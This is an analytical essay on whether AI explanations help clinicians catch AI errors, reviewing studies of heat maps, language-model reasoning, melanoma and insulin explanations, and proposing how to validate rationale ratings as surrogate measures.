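*How medical AI has fundamentally changed how physicians research*, a report by the market-research company ZoomRx on specialists in cancer and blood disease, puts a visit to an AI platform at roughly 41 seconds. If that is typical, most clinicians only have time to read the answer and perhaps glance at a source.

Judging the evidence takes longer. Chanda and colleagues expected their physicians to need 20 to 30 minutes for 16 questions, or about 75 to 110 seconds per question. This estimate included the time to answer without help first, and the relevant sentences were already highlighted.

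In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), Feng, Patel and colleagues asked 149 American physicians to compare pairs of AI answers to questions that doctors had sent to OpenEvidence. The median comparison took 127 seconds. The physicians agreed barely more than chance on which answer was easier to verify (kappa 0.09), and agreed more on accuracy and the other qualities they rated (0.23 to 0.38). The low agreement on verifiability may be partly because about two thirds of the physicians saw the answers without citations. Still, a hospital should be wary of a claim that a tool's answers are easy to verify if the claim rests on a few doctors' impressions.

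Neither study required physicians to track down a source. Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman point out that when a summary of a patient's record cites a whole document, clinicians often have to search through long notes by hand. They designed an interface that links each sentence to its source, so clinicians can click to inspect it. Peng and Feng suggest that citations may discourage people from checking when checking is laborious, though they have not tested this.

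Flags could help clinicians find more errors in the time they spend checking. Suppose that a program could reproduce the physicians' majority ratings of CORA's 192 answers, and that a thorough check takes two minutes and always catches an error if there is one. Checking every answer would take 6.4 hours and find all 24 errors, or one every 16 minutes. Checking only the 38 flagged answers would take 76 minutes and find 13 errors, or about one every six minutes.

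The drawback is that the other 11 errors would reach the clinician without a flag and with a citation that seemed to support them. Li and colleagues warn that people may trust a fluent, well-cited rationale too much when it is wrong. The absence of a flag could make this worse. A hospital might accept that risk for questions where a mistake is easy to reverse, but require a full check, including of the patient's recent hospital letters, before a clinician starts a dangerous drug.

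## Whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions when the AI is wrong

Physicians using CORA gave up about a third of their right answers when its advice was wrong, but nobody in that study saw the advice without citations. Testing whether an explanation protects clinicians from bad advice requires giving some clinicians the advice with an explanation and others the same advice without one. Many studies instead compare clinicians who have an AI that explains its advice with clinicians who have no AI, so any difference could come entirely from the advice.

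### Heat maps that revealed a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) made the right comparison on a large scale in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) was a cause.

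Each clinician saw two patients without AI and six with it. Three of the six came with predictions from a standard model, and the other three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly chose 226 clinicians to see a heat map with each prediction, while the other 231 saw only the predictions. The accuracies with AI in this table are calculated from the changes that Jabbour and colleagues report.

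| | Accuracy | Change from no AI, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Heat maps reduced the harm from the biased models by only 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They could plausibly have removed more than half of the harm or slightly increased it.

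On these estimates, using the AI without heat maps would improve a hospital's overall accuracy only if fewer than about one in five predictions were biased. With heat maps, the limit would be about one in three. That improvement would be useful if real, but the differences behind it could be due to chance. Even with heat maps, patients affected by the bias would be worse off than if their clinicians had no AI.

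The heat maps failed to prevent misdiagnoses even though they showed what was wrong with the AI. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model had learned to estimate patients' ages, and the researchers presented its output as the likelihood of pneumonia. Its heat map highlighted bones, because bone density is a clue to age. Some clinicians who saw one of these heat maps still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

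To benefit from this heat map, a clinician had to notice that the highlights lay outside the lungs, realise that bones can reveal age, and conclude that the prediction was not based on signs of infection. That is a lot to expect of a hospital doctor looking at one X-ray, so a faithful explanation can fail to help a reader who doesn't understand it.

Heat maps have not helped much more in later studies, even with specialists. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with AI predictions, then with heat maps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% with the heat maps. The last increase was not significant, and might have come from seeing the scans again. In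 another study, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with heat maps while treating real patients and did not change their diagnoses.

The review also found few tests of what happens when the AI is wrong. Only six studies explicitly tested safety, for instance by including cases that the AI had misclassified. Two of these found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Many more studies, 33, explicitly measured trust or confidence, and 24 of them found that explanations increased it. About two thirds of the review's 51 studies involved ten clinicians or fewer.

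In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians agreed with the AI in 86% of the cases it got wrong. It is hard to know how much of this was over-reliance, because clinicians make some of the same mistakes unaided. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured how often doctors made the same mistakes as an AI, both when they saw its suggestions and when they didn't. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In a randomly chosen subset, the AI listened and displayed possible diagnoses with brief rationales. In the rest, it produced suggestions that the doctors couldn't see.

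When the AI's suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. Seeing the suggestion therefore accounted for only about 17 points of the agreement, and that difference was not statistically significant. The AI helped overall, raising the share of consultations in which the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three from 62.3% to 74.6%. One author works for the company that makes the tool. No doctor saw the suggestions without the rationales, so the study can't separate their effects.

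### Written reasoning for radiologists

A language model can put into words what a heat map leaves clinicians to work out. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether this helps. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose the same 20 patients from brief descriptions and CT or MRI scans, which gave 2,020 assessments. The cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine* image quiz, but the radiologists had to type a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups:

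- 24 had no AI
- 24 saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation
- 30 saw its five most likely diagnoses in order, each with a short justification
- 23 saw a diagnosis with the step-by-step reasoning that led to it

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than radiologists without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The gain was 5.0 points with the plain diagnosis and 2.5 with the ranked list, and neither was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining a diagnosis helps physicians find and correct the model's errors.

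The 12.2 points include the effect of the advice itself. Comparing the reasoning with the plain diagnosis is a better measure of the reasoning's effect, and that advantage was 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2). It was no longer significant at the 5% level after the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics.

Some of the advantage probably came from better answers, because the researchers used a different prompt for each format and GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. In the table, a radiologist "followed" the AI if their diagnosis matched the AI's, or the first one on its list. The ranges cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations.

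| What the radiologist saw | AI right, of 20 cases | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 15 | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list of five | 13 (first on the list) | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 | 91% to 94% | 30% |

One more right answer in 20 could raise the accuracy of radiologists who adopted it by up to five points, which would explain most of the 7.2. Spitzer and colleagues tried to rule this out in two ways. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that accounted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was right. But it had no significant advantage when they looked only at cases where the diagnoses and explanations were right in every format or wrong in every format. Accuracy in those cases was about 90% with the plain diagnosis, 94% with step-by-step reasoning and 96%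 with the ranked list.

The percentages for those cases are consistent with a subset of only eight patients. The AI was probably right about nearly all of them, since the radiologists would be unlikely to have scored so high otherwise. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about what happens when the AI is wrong. Spitzer and colleagues also point out that it leaves out cases in which the AI's help made more difference.

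The figures for wrong diagnoses are a more direct test, and they don't support the claim that reasoning helped radiologists catch errors. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses in about 28 of 92 decisions (30%) when they saw the reasoning and in about 34 of 120 (28%) when they saw only the diagnosis (counts calculated from the published percentages). The wrong diagnoses came from only four or five cases in each of these two formats, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm. Step-by-step reasoning appeared to protect against errors only when compared with the ranked list.

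The radiologists also did not seem to judge the diagnosis by checking the steps. When the diagnosis was right, those who saw step-by-step reasoning agreed with it 90.8% of the time if the explanation was correct and 94.0% if it was incorrect. They may have recognised the right diagnosis from the scan. In the other two formats, an incorrect explanation lowered agreement with a right diagnosis by 9 to 13 percentage points, so explanations sometimes did matter.

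Newer models can produce larger gains. *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI* (2026) reports that radiologists' accuracy rose from 74.6% to 90.6% when they saw diagnoses and reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. But the study can't show how much the reasoning contributed, because no group saw the diagnoses alone. Reading time fell from 61 to 53 seconds even though there was more to read, so it is unlikely that many radiologists checked the reasoning closely.

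### The same advice with different reasons

The formats in the radiology trial differed in their answers as well as their reasons. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that kept the AI's advice the same and changed only whether reasons came with it. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patients with type 2 diabetes, first without AI, then with an AI's recommended dose, and then with that dose and a list of the factors that had raised or lowered it. The stages were at least a week apart. A panel of three specialists set the reference doses.

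| | Average error, in units of insulin | Average confidence, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| AI dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| AI dose with explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The explanation reduced the average error by a further 0.12 units, and it raised confidence more clearly than accuracy. The reduction in error was not statistically significant and would rarely matter to a patient, since most insulin pens adjust the dose in whole units.

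He and colleagues then replaced the explanations for ten cases with faulty ones, without telling the clinicians. The researchers made these by shuffling the factors and their effects, and experts checked that the results made no medical sense. The AI's benefit shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior clinicians.

This is some evidence that clinicians respond to the content of an explanation as well as its presence. But the benefit score combined accuracy with confidence, so part of the fall in the score could have been a loss of confidence, which is a sensible reaction to a nonsensical explanation. Ten cases and eight clinicians are also too few to measure the effect well. And because the experiment corrupted the reasons rather than the doses, it can't show whether a good explanation would help a clinician reject a dangerous dose.

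The method that He and colleagues used to create the good explanations could even make dangerous doses harder to spot. Their first explanations often disagreed with medical knowledge, so doctors and engineers added rules about what an explanation should contain, without changing the model that chose the doses. The share of the factors experts named as most important in a set of cases that appeared in the explanation's top ten rose from 58.6% to 80.6%.

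In one case, a patient's insulin before lunch had dropped from 6 to 3 units, and blood sugar after lunch had risen. The original explanation gave this combination as a reason for a lower dose, which is medically wrong. After the researchers added the rules, the explanation gave it as a reason for a higher dose. The rules may have corrected an explanation that misdescribed the model. But if the model really had treated the combination as a reason for a lower dose, the rules removed the evidence of that error, and a clinician would see sensible reasons for a dose the model had reached through faulty reasoning.

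Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, tested whether reading an AI's reasoning helps clinicians who have already seen its suggestions. Twenty-eight physicians at a Chinese hospital each diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases, first unaided, then after seeing ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1, and again after reading its reasoning. Their scores rose significantly after they saw the suggestions, but did not rise significantly further after they read the reasoning.

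When the right diagnosis was missing from the list, physicians' answers usually stayed the same or got worse, and reading the reasoning did not change this. Yu and colleagues estimate that a list without the right diagnosis multiplied the odds of no improvement by 46 (confidence interval 6 to 5,868), and by 54 (7 to 6,921) once physicians had read the reasoning. The intervals are wide, so the estimates are very imprecise.

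These odds also overstate how often bad lists misled physicians. A list without the correct diagnosis couldn't suggest it, and the analysis grouped physicians whose answers stayed the same with those whose answers got worse. The finding that the reasoning didn't help is more useful. A physician reading arguments for ten wrong diagnoses might have noticed a finding that none of them explained, but there is no sign that this happened often enough to matter.

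### Explanations modelled on dermatologists' reasoning

Melanoma diagnosis is a good test of whether agreement with expert reasoning makes AI safer to use, because dermatologists have an established vocabulary for their reasons. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda, Hauser and colleagues had 14 dermatologists mark and name the features that supported the diagnosis in 3,611 images of skin lesions. The researchers then trained an AI to find the same features, such as black dots near the edge of a mole. The AI diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two melanoma features, so its stated reasons determined its answer. It then named the features and outlined them on the image.

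The researchers measured how well the AI's reasons matched those of clinicians with this formula:

*overlap = 2 × features that both lists share ÷ total number of features on the two lists*

If a dermatologist names two features and the AI names three, with one in common, the overlap is (2 × 1) ÷ (2 + 3), or 0.4. The average overlap was 0.27 between the AI and a clinician and 0.28 between two clinicians. By this measure, the AI agreed with clinicians about as much as they agreed with one another.

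To test whether these explanations helped, the study had clinicians diagnose images without AI, then with the AI's diagnoses, and finally with the explanations as well. Their average accuracy, with melanomas and harmless moles counting equally, was 66.2% without AI, 72.3% with the diagnoses and 73.2% with the explanations. The last increase was not significant, but the explanations raised clinicians' trust in the AI by an average of 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%.

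Agreement with the AI also rose, including when it was wrong. The 116 clinicians agreed with 63.0% of its errors when they saw only the diagnosis and 67.9% when they also saw the explanation. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.2 points lower to 10.9 points higher, so the increase could be due to chance. Still, if the explanations had made clinicians better at catching errors, the rate should have fallen.

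Clinicians' trust in the AI had little to do with how closely its reasons matched their own. Among images where the two agreed on the diagnosis, the correlation between trust and the overlap in their reasons was only 0.09. Agreement on the diagnosis mattered far more. Trust averaged 7.6 when the clinician agreed with the AI and 4.8 when they did not. Chanda and colleagues had shown that dermatologist-like explanations increase trust, but not that trust depends much on how closely those explanations match the individual clinician's reasons.

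In a follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each. Their accuracy rose slightly, from 79.9% with the AI's diagnoses alone to 82.7% when explanations accompanied them. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did equally well.

The researchers suggest several reasons why this study found a gain and the first did not. The AI was more accurate, it showed only the explanation it was most confident in, and dermatologists no longer had to rate their trust and confidence. They had also trained the new version to predict the diagnosis separately from the features, which probably weakened the link between the AI's stated reasons and its answer. If so, accuracy improved with explanations less closely tied to that answer.

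The dermatologists always saw the images without explanations first, so part of the gain may have come from seeing them a second time. The researchers think this unlikely because doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. They also found no significant difference in the dermatologists' eye movements between the two stages when the AI was wrong, but eye movements can't show whether the dermatologists rejected more of its errors.

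### Why clinicians follow wrong advice

Clinicians may over-rely on AI partly because fluent, confident text convinces them more than the evidence justifies. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. The melanoma and insulin studies are consistent with it, since explanations raised confidence more clearly than accuracy. But the radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with reasoning as without it, so advice can mislead clinicians even without a persuasive argument.

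Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures for very experienced radiologists were 82.3% and 45.5%. Real systems make far fewer errors, so the experiment doesn't measure how often AI misleads radiologists in practice, but it shows that wrong suggestions can mislead even specialists.

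Another possible cause is anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees pulls their judgement towards it. Anchoring would occur with advice from people too. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

In the radiology trial, radiologists who saw a ranked list of diagnoses followed its first suggestion in most of the cases where that suggestion was wrong. The list might have been expected to help, since doctors consider several diagnoses partly to avoid anchoring. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on fault trees, diagrams of the possible causes of a failure. People tend to think such a diagram is complete and overlook causes missing from it. A list of five diagnoses may likewise discourage radiologists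 from considering others.

The effort of checking may matter more than persuasion or anchoring. Sánchez points out that a doctor can check a highlighted spot on a mammogram by looking at it, whereas checking an open-ended diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. If so, an explanation helps only if checking it is easier than solving the case. The heat map that highlighted bones failed because it was hard to interpret.

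Easy checks can mislead too, because each claim that the GP confirmed in the apixaban rationale would make the advice seem safer.

Explanations are least useful when the AI misses a tumour, because it can't give a rationale for something it hasn't detected. The miss can still mislead clinicians. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors.

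### Attempts to reduce over-reliance

If anchoring is the cause, clinicians should decide before they see the AI's advice. Sánchez proposes that they form their own hypotheses first and treat the AI's answer as one more piece of evidence. The physicians in the CORA, insulin and rare-disease studies all decided first, yet wrong advice still led CORA's physicians to abandon some right answers. Deciding first may have made this less frequent, but none of these studies had a comparison group that saw the advice first.

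Clinicians who form their own view before seeing the AI's advice may resist good advice as well as bad. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. The rare-disease study suggests that late advice can still be useful, at least to physicians who know they are outside their field. A hospital could reserve this precaution for decisions where accepting bad advice is more dangerous than missing good advice. A GP who had to list any reasons against an anticoagulant before opening the AI's answer might have looked for a recent bleed.

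Explanations can also be redesigned to make clinicians think harder. In Ud Din and colleagues' review, the two studies that found a safety benefit both took this approach. One used "frictional" AI, which deliberately makes advice take more effort to accept. The other used "judicial" explanations, which present contrasting arguments instead of arguing only for the AI's answer. In one of the two studies, examples of other cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. These results are promising but come from only two studies.

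More detail doesn't seem to help. In another study in the review, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer cases with increasingly detailed explanations. The extra detail made the explanations harder to understand and reduced diagnostic accuracy, but didn't affect trust.

Developers could also show how certain the AI is. The 2024 melanoma study did this in the stage with explanations, but average trust was almost identical for confident predictions (6.95) and uncertain ones (6.96). Clinicians were slightly less confident in their own diagnoses when the AI was uncertain. Because showing uncertainty this way hardly changed trust in the AI, it is unlikely to prevent many errors, although a more prominent warning might work better.

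Training clinicians is not a reliable remedy on its own. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Some of them received AI advice with deliberate errors in half of the cases, and they reasoned less accurately than colleagues who received unaltered advice. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show how much it helped.

### Who benefits from explanations

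Good advice tends to help inexperienced clinicians and non-specialists most, because they have more to learn from it. In the rare-disease study, recently qualified physicians and senior physicians from other fields improved significantly, while blood specialists did not. The study's four groups no longer differed significantly after seeing the AI's suggestions. Junior clinicians also gained most in the insulin and brain MRI studies.

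Less experienced clinicians are also more vulnerable to bad advice. Inexperienced radiologists did worst when an AI gave wrong suggestions about mammograms, and faulty explanations of insulin doses harmed junior clinicians' decisions most. So even if an AI helps junior doctors more on average, their use of it may need closer supervision.

It is less clear who gains from explanations as opposed to advice. In the first melanoma study, clinicians who took part in scientific discussions about a technique for examining skin lesions gained most from the explanations. Those who rarely used the technique did best with the diagnosis alone, and their accuracy fell most when explanations were added. That would make sense if people need expertise to judge an explanation. But the correlation between experience and gains from explanations was weak (0.2), and the follow-up, which measured experience in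 years, found no correlation. In the radiology trial, step-by-step reasoning was associated with better results for both generalists and subspecialists.

Expertise may also be too narrow to help with a particular error. The GP in the apixaban case knows how to assess stroke risk but is less likely to know how long to wait after a subdural haematoma.

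## What it would take to validate rationale quality as a measure of trustworthiness

Drug researchers often want to know whether a treatment helps people live longer, but deaths can take years to accumulate. So they measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. A measure that stands in for the outcome patients care about is called a surrogate endpoint. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, review the methods statisticians have developed since 1989 for deciding whether a surrogate is reliable. Expert ratings of rationales are also surrogates when evaluators use them instead of measuring the decisions clinicians make with an AI system.

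### A surrogate that misled doctors

After a heart attack, some people have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. *Proceedings of the 3rd annual Acute Cardiac Unloading and REcovery (A-CURE) symposium* notes that patients with these beats tend to do worse. According to *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, an extra beat comes before the chamber has filled, so the heart pumps too little blood, and such beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic and often fatal rhythm. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, so doctors had good reason to expect those drugs to save lives.

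The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial included only patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs could suppress, and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final results for two of the drugs, flecainide and encainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 20 people treated. The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from abnormal heart rhythms, but 43 patients on a drug died this way, compared with 16 on placebo.

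The extra heartbeats were a sign of danger, but suppressing them did not remove it, and the drugs themselves caused harm. A muddled rationale may likewise be a sign that a model is handling a case poorly. Training the model to write more clearly would remove that sign whether or not the model got better at handling the case.

### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition of a surrogate. Testing whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid way to test whether it affects the true outcome. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, lists four conditions that researchers use to check this. For rationales, the "treatment" could be a change to an AI system, the surrogate could be the expert rating, and the outcome could be whether clinicians decide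 correctly. The conditions would then be:

1. The change improves clinicians' decisions.
2. The change improves the ratings.
3. Better ratings go with better decisions.
4. Once researchers account for the ratings, the change has no remaining effect on decisions.

The last condition means the change can't affect decisions by any other route. The heart drugs affected survival by another route, which is how they could suppress the extra beats and still kill people. A change to an AI system could also have effects by another route. Suppose a developer makes rationales more thorough and the ratings go up, but the new text takes twice as long to read. If busy GPs stop reading it and just follow the recommendation, their decisions could get worse.

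*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. One difficulty is that the last criterion requires evidence that an effect is absent, and a small study can easily miss a real effect.

### Choosing an answer and choosing a system

A measure can predict how individual patients will do without predicting which treatments work. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from breast cancer. Patients whose tumours disappear after drug treatment before surgery have relapses and other serious events at less than half the rate of patients whose tumours remain (hazard ratio 0.44). Yet drugs that made more tumours disappear did not reliably prevent more of these events. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on tumour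 disappearance explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on these events.

Other surrogates predict the final outcome better. In trials of drugs for early HER2-positive breast cancer, the effect on disease-free survival explained 85% of the variation in the effect on overall survival. Using disease-free survival as the surrogate could roughly halve the time until researchers can analyse a trial.

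Rationale ratings also have two uses. A GP might use the quality of a rationale to decide whether to believe one answer, while a hospital might use average ratings to choose between two systems. Savage and colleagues found that flawed rationales from GPT-4 often accompanied wrong answers. Such evidence supports only the GP's use.

Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why a surrogate can work for individual patients but not for comparing treatments, and each could apply to rationales:

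- **Confounding.** Healthier patients tend to do well on both the surrogate and the outcome. Easy cases may similarly produce both good rationales and right answers, even if improving the rationales would not improve anything else.
- **Direct effects.** A treatment can affect survival without going through the surrogate, as the heart drugs did.
- **Reactions to the surrogate.** Doctors may treat a patient more aggressively if the tumour has not disappeared, which narrows the difference in survival. Clinicians may likewise check advice more carefully when its rationale is poor, so a system with worse rationales could lead to equally good decisions.

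Schultzberg (2026) proves in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* that a surrogate can meet Prentice's conditions within every trial and still be useless for predicting which changes will work. The reverse can also happen. The paper illustrates the problem with 183 experiments on news headlines. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the experiments measured how many people clicked. Both measurements were fairly precise, but changes in the ratings explained only about 2% of the variation in changes in clicks.

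Schultzberg also calculated that a new headline's rating would have to improve by 134 points, on a scale that goes up to 100, before an editor could safely adopt it without an experiment. This is not very surprising, because clarity and clicks are different goals, but the quality of an argument is also different from the quality of a clinician's decision.

### Five tests, from cheapest to most expensive

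To validate rationale ratings, researchers would need to show that:

1. raters agree about rationales without knowing whether the answers were right
2. low ratings detect AI errors, with a stated sensitivity and specificity
3. randomly changing the quality of rationales changes clinicians' decisions
4. systems with better-rated rationales lead to better decisions
5. the relation holds in new hospitals and after the model changes

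**Agreement.** Raters should see the patient's whole record but not the outcome, and should rate rationales for right and wrong answers in random order. Using language models as raters requires separate validation. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) found that when frontier models were given only a published rubric, their scores often matched physicians' scores poorly and differed between models. The study's own judge, PrecepTron, was trained on physicians' scores and can adapt to a particular panel of physicians from a handful of its ratings, so it would presumably pick up the panel's blind spots too.

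Agreement among raters is not enough to validate a measure of rationale quality, because raters can share a mistake. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Consilium* that consensus can't stand in for quality when several AI models discuss a case. The same is true of human raters who have all seen the same incomplete record.

**Detecting errors.** Researchers can measure how well low ratings detect AI errors, just as they can for missing citations. They should decide in advance what counts as low, so that they can't pick whichever cut-off looks best afterwards. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends setting endpoints in advance, and says researchers may also set thresholds for passing or failing.

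If the true sensitivity is 65%, researchers need about 350 wrong answers to estimate it to within five percentage points. For a system that is wrong 10% of the time, that means collecting about 3,500 answers. Experts could rate every wrong answer and only a random sample of the right ones, because sensitivity depends only on the wrong answers and specificity only on the right ones. Researchers should also report sensitivity separately for dangerous omissions, because a high overall figure could hide a low one for these errors.

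A rating of rationale quality could detect errors reliably without helping clinicians make better decisions, because trained raters with half an hour per case may notice flaws that a GP with one minute would miss. Only an experiment with clinicians can show whether the quality of a rationale affects their decisions.

**Comparing systems.** This test requires several AI systems, each with ratings of its rationales and a trial of how clinicians decide with it. Raman and colleagues point out that even a well-designed benchmark cannot establish whether a proxy tracks real outcomes, because that requires outcome data. A single trial in which the better-rated system wins is weak evidence, since it provides only one comparison. Even with 12 trials, the estimate of 3% for breast tumours had a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 25%.

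Imprecise trials can also hide a real relation. In Schultzberg's example, changes in a rating truly explain 60% of the variation in outcomes, but random error in both measurements lowers the measured figure to 24%. Researchers can correct for this if they know how precise each measurement was.

If the relation between rationale quality and the outcome is strong enough, researchers can calculate a surrogate threshold effect, which Weir and Taylor describe as the smallest improvement in the surrogate that would predict an improvement in the outcome. If that threshold were half a point on a five-point scale, a hospital could ignore a vendor's claim that an update had raised its average rationale rating from 4.1 to 4.3.

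**New places and later versions.** A valid surrogate can stop working. Buyse and colleagues report that time to disease progression was once an excellent surrogate for survival in advanced bowel cancer. Across ten trials, a treatment's effect on time to progression explained 98% of the variation in its effect on survival, but in a more recent analysis of 22 trials it explained 46%. One likely reason is that doctors now have more treatments to offer after the cancer progresses. Rationale ratings could similarly lose their value if, for example, clinicians stop reading rationales once they are used to a system.

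Alaa and colleagues suggest that hospitals test public benchmarks against their own records and report how well each one matches those records. Hospitals could test rationale ratings the same way. But a hospital that approves updates based on ratings alone will stop collecting the evidence that would reveal a problem. Schultzberg recommends running full experiments on a random sample of the updates whose ratings are good enough for approval.

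### A trial that separates the rationale from the advice

The most informative experiment would combine right and wrong advice with good, poor and no rationales, which makes six combinations. It could work like this:

1. Researchers collect cases with known answers, along with right advice for some and wrong advice for others.
2. For each piece of advice, they prepare a good rationale and a poor one. Raters who don't know the answers confirm which is which.
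3. A clinician reads a case and makes a decision alone.
4. The clinician sees the advice with a good rationale, a poor one or none, chosen at random.
5. The clinician makes a final decision.

The advice for a case is the same whichever rationale comes with it, so any difference between the groups must come from the rationale. The poor rationales should have the faults that the rating is supposed to measure, such as a missing finding or a citation that doesn't support the claim. If they were only shorter, the trial would measure the effect of length instead. The good rationales for wrong advice should be as convincing as the one for apixaban.

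Researchers should then report RAIR (how often clinicians accept good advice they need) and RSR (how often they resist bad advice) separately. Here is one set of invented results:

| | No rationale | Poor rationale | Good rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 60% | 50% | 75% |
| RSR | 65% | 80% | 50% |

In this example, good rationales make clinicians follow both right and wrong advice more often. Whether rationales protect patients from the AI's errors depends on how often its wrong answers come with good rationales. If 80% of them do and the rest have poor ones, clinicians who were right will keep their answers 56% of the time when the AI is wrong, which is worse than with no rationales at all. If only 20% do, those clinicians will keep their answers 74% of the time. Rationales make no difference overall when half of the wrong answers come with good ones. The trial therefore needs to be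 paired with the test of whether low ratings detect errors.

Earlier experiments show that one combined figure is not enough, because it can hide what happens when the AI is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But when the AI was wrong, people corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. That drop could be due to chance, but there is no sign that explanations helped people spot errors.

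*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples led to a higher RAIR than explanations that only listed important features. They also lowered RSR by somewhere between 1.0% and 24.6% compared with no explanation. These two effects could have cancelled out if researchers had measured only accuracy.

### How many decisions the trial needs

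Suppose RSR is 65% without a rationale, close to the figure for physicians using CORA, and researchers want to know whether good rationales lower it to 50%. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The standard formula is:

*decisions per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.50) ÷ (0.65 − 0.50)²*

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The result is about 167 decisions per group.

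Only decisions in which the clinician was right and the AI wrong count towards RSR. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, 48 of 736 decisions (6.5%) met this condition. At that rate, researchers would need about 2,560 decisions per group to get 167 that count, or about 7,680 across three groups, one for each kind of rationale. If each clinician made 16 decisions, as in the CORA study, the trial would need about 480 clinicians, compared with 46 in CORA.

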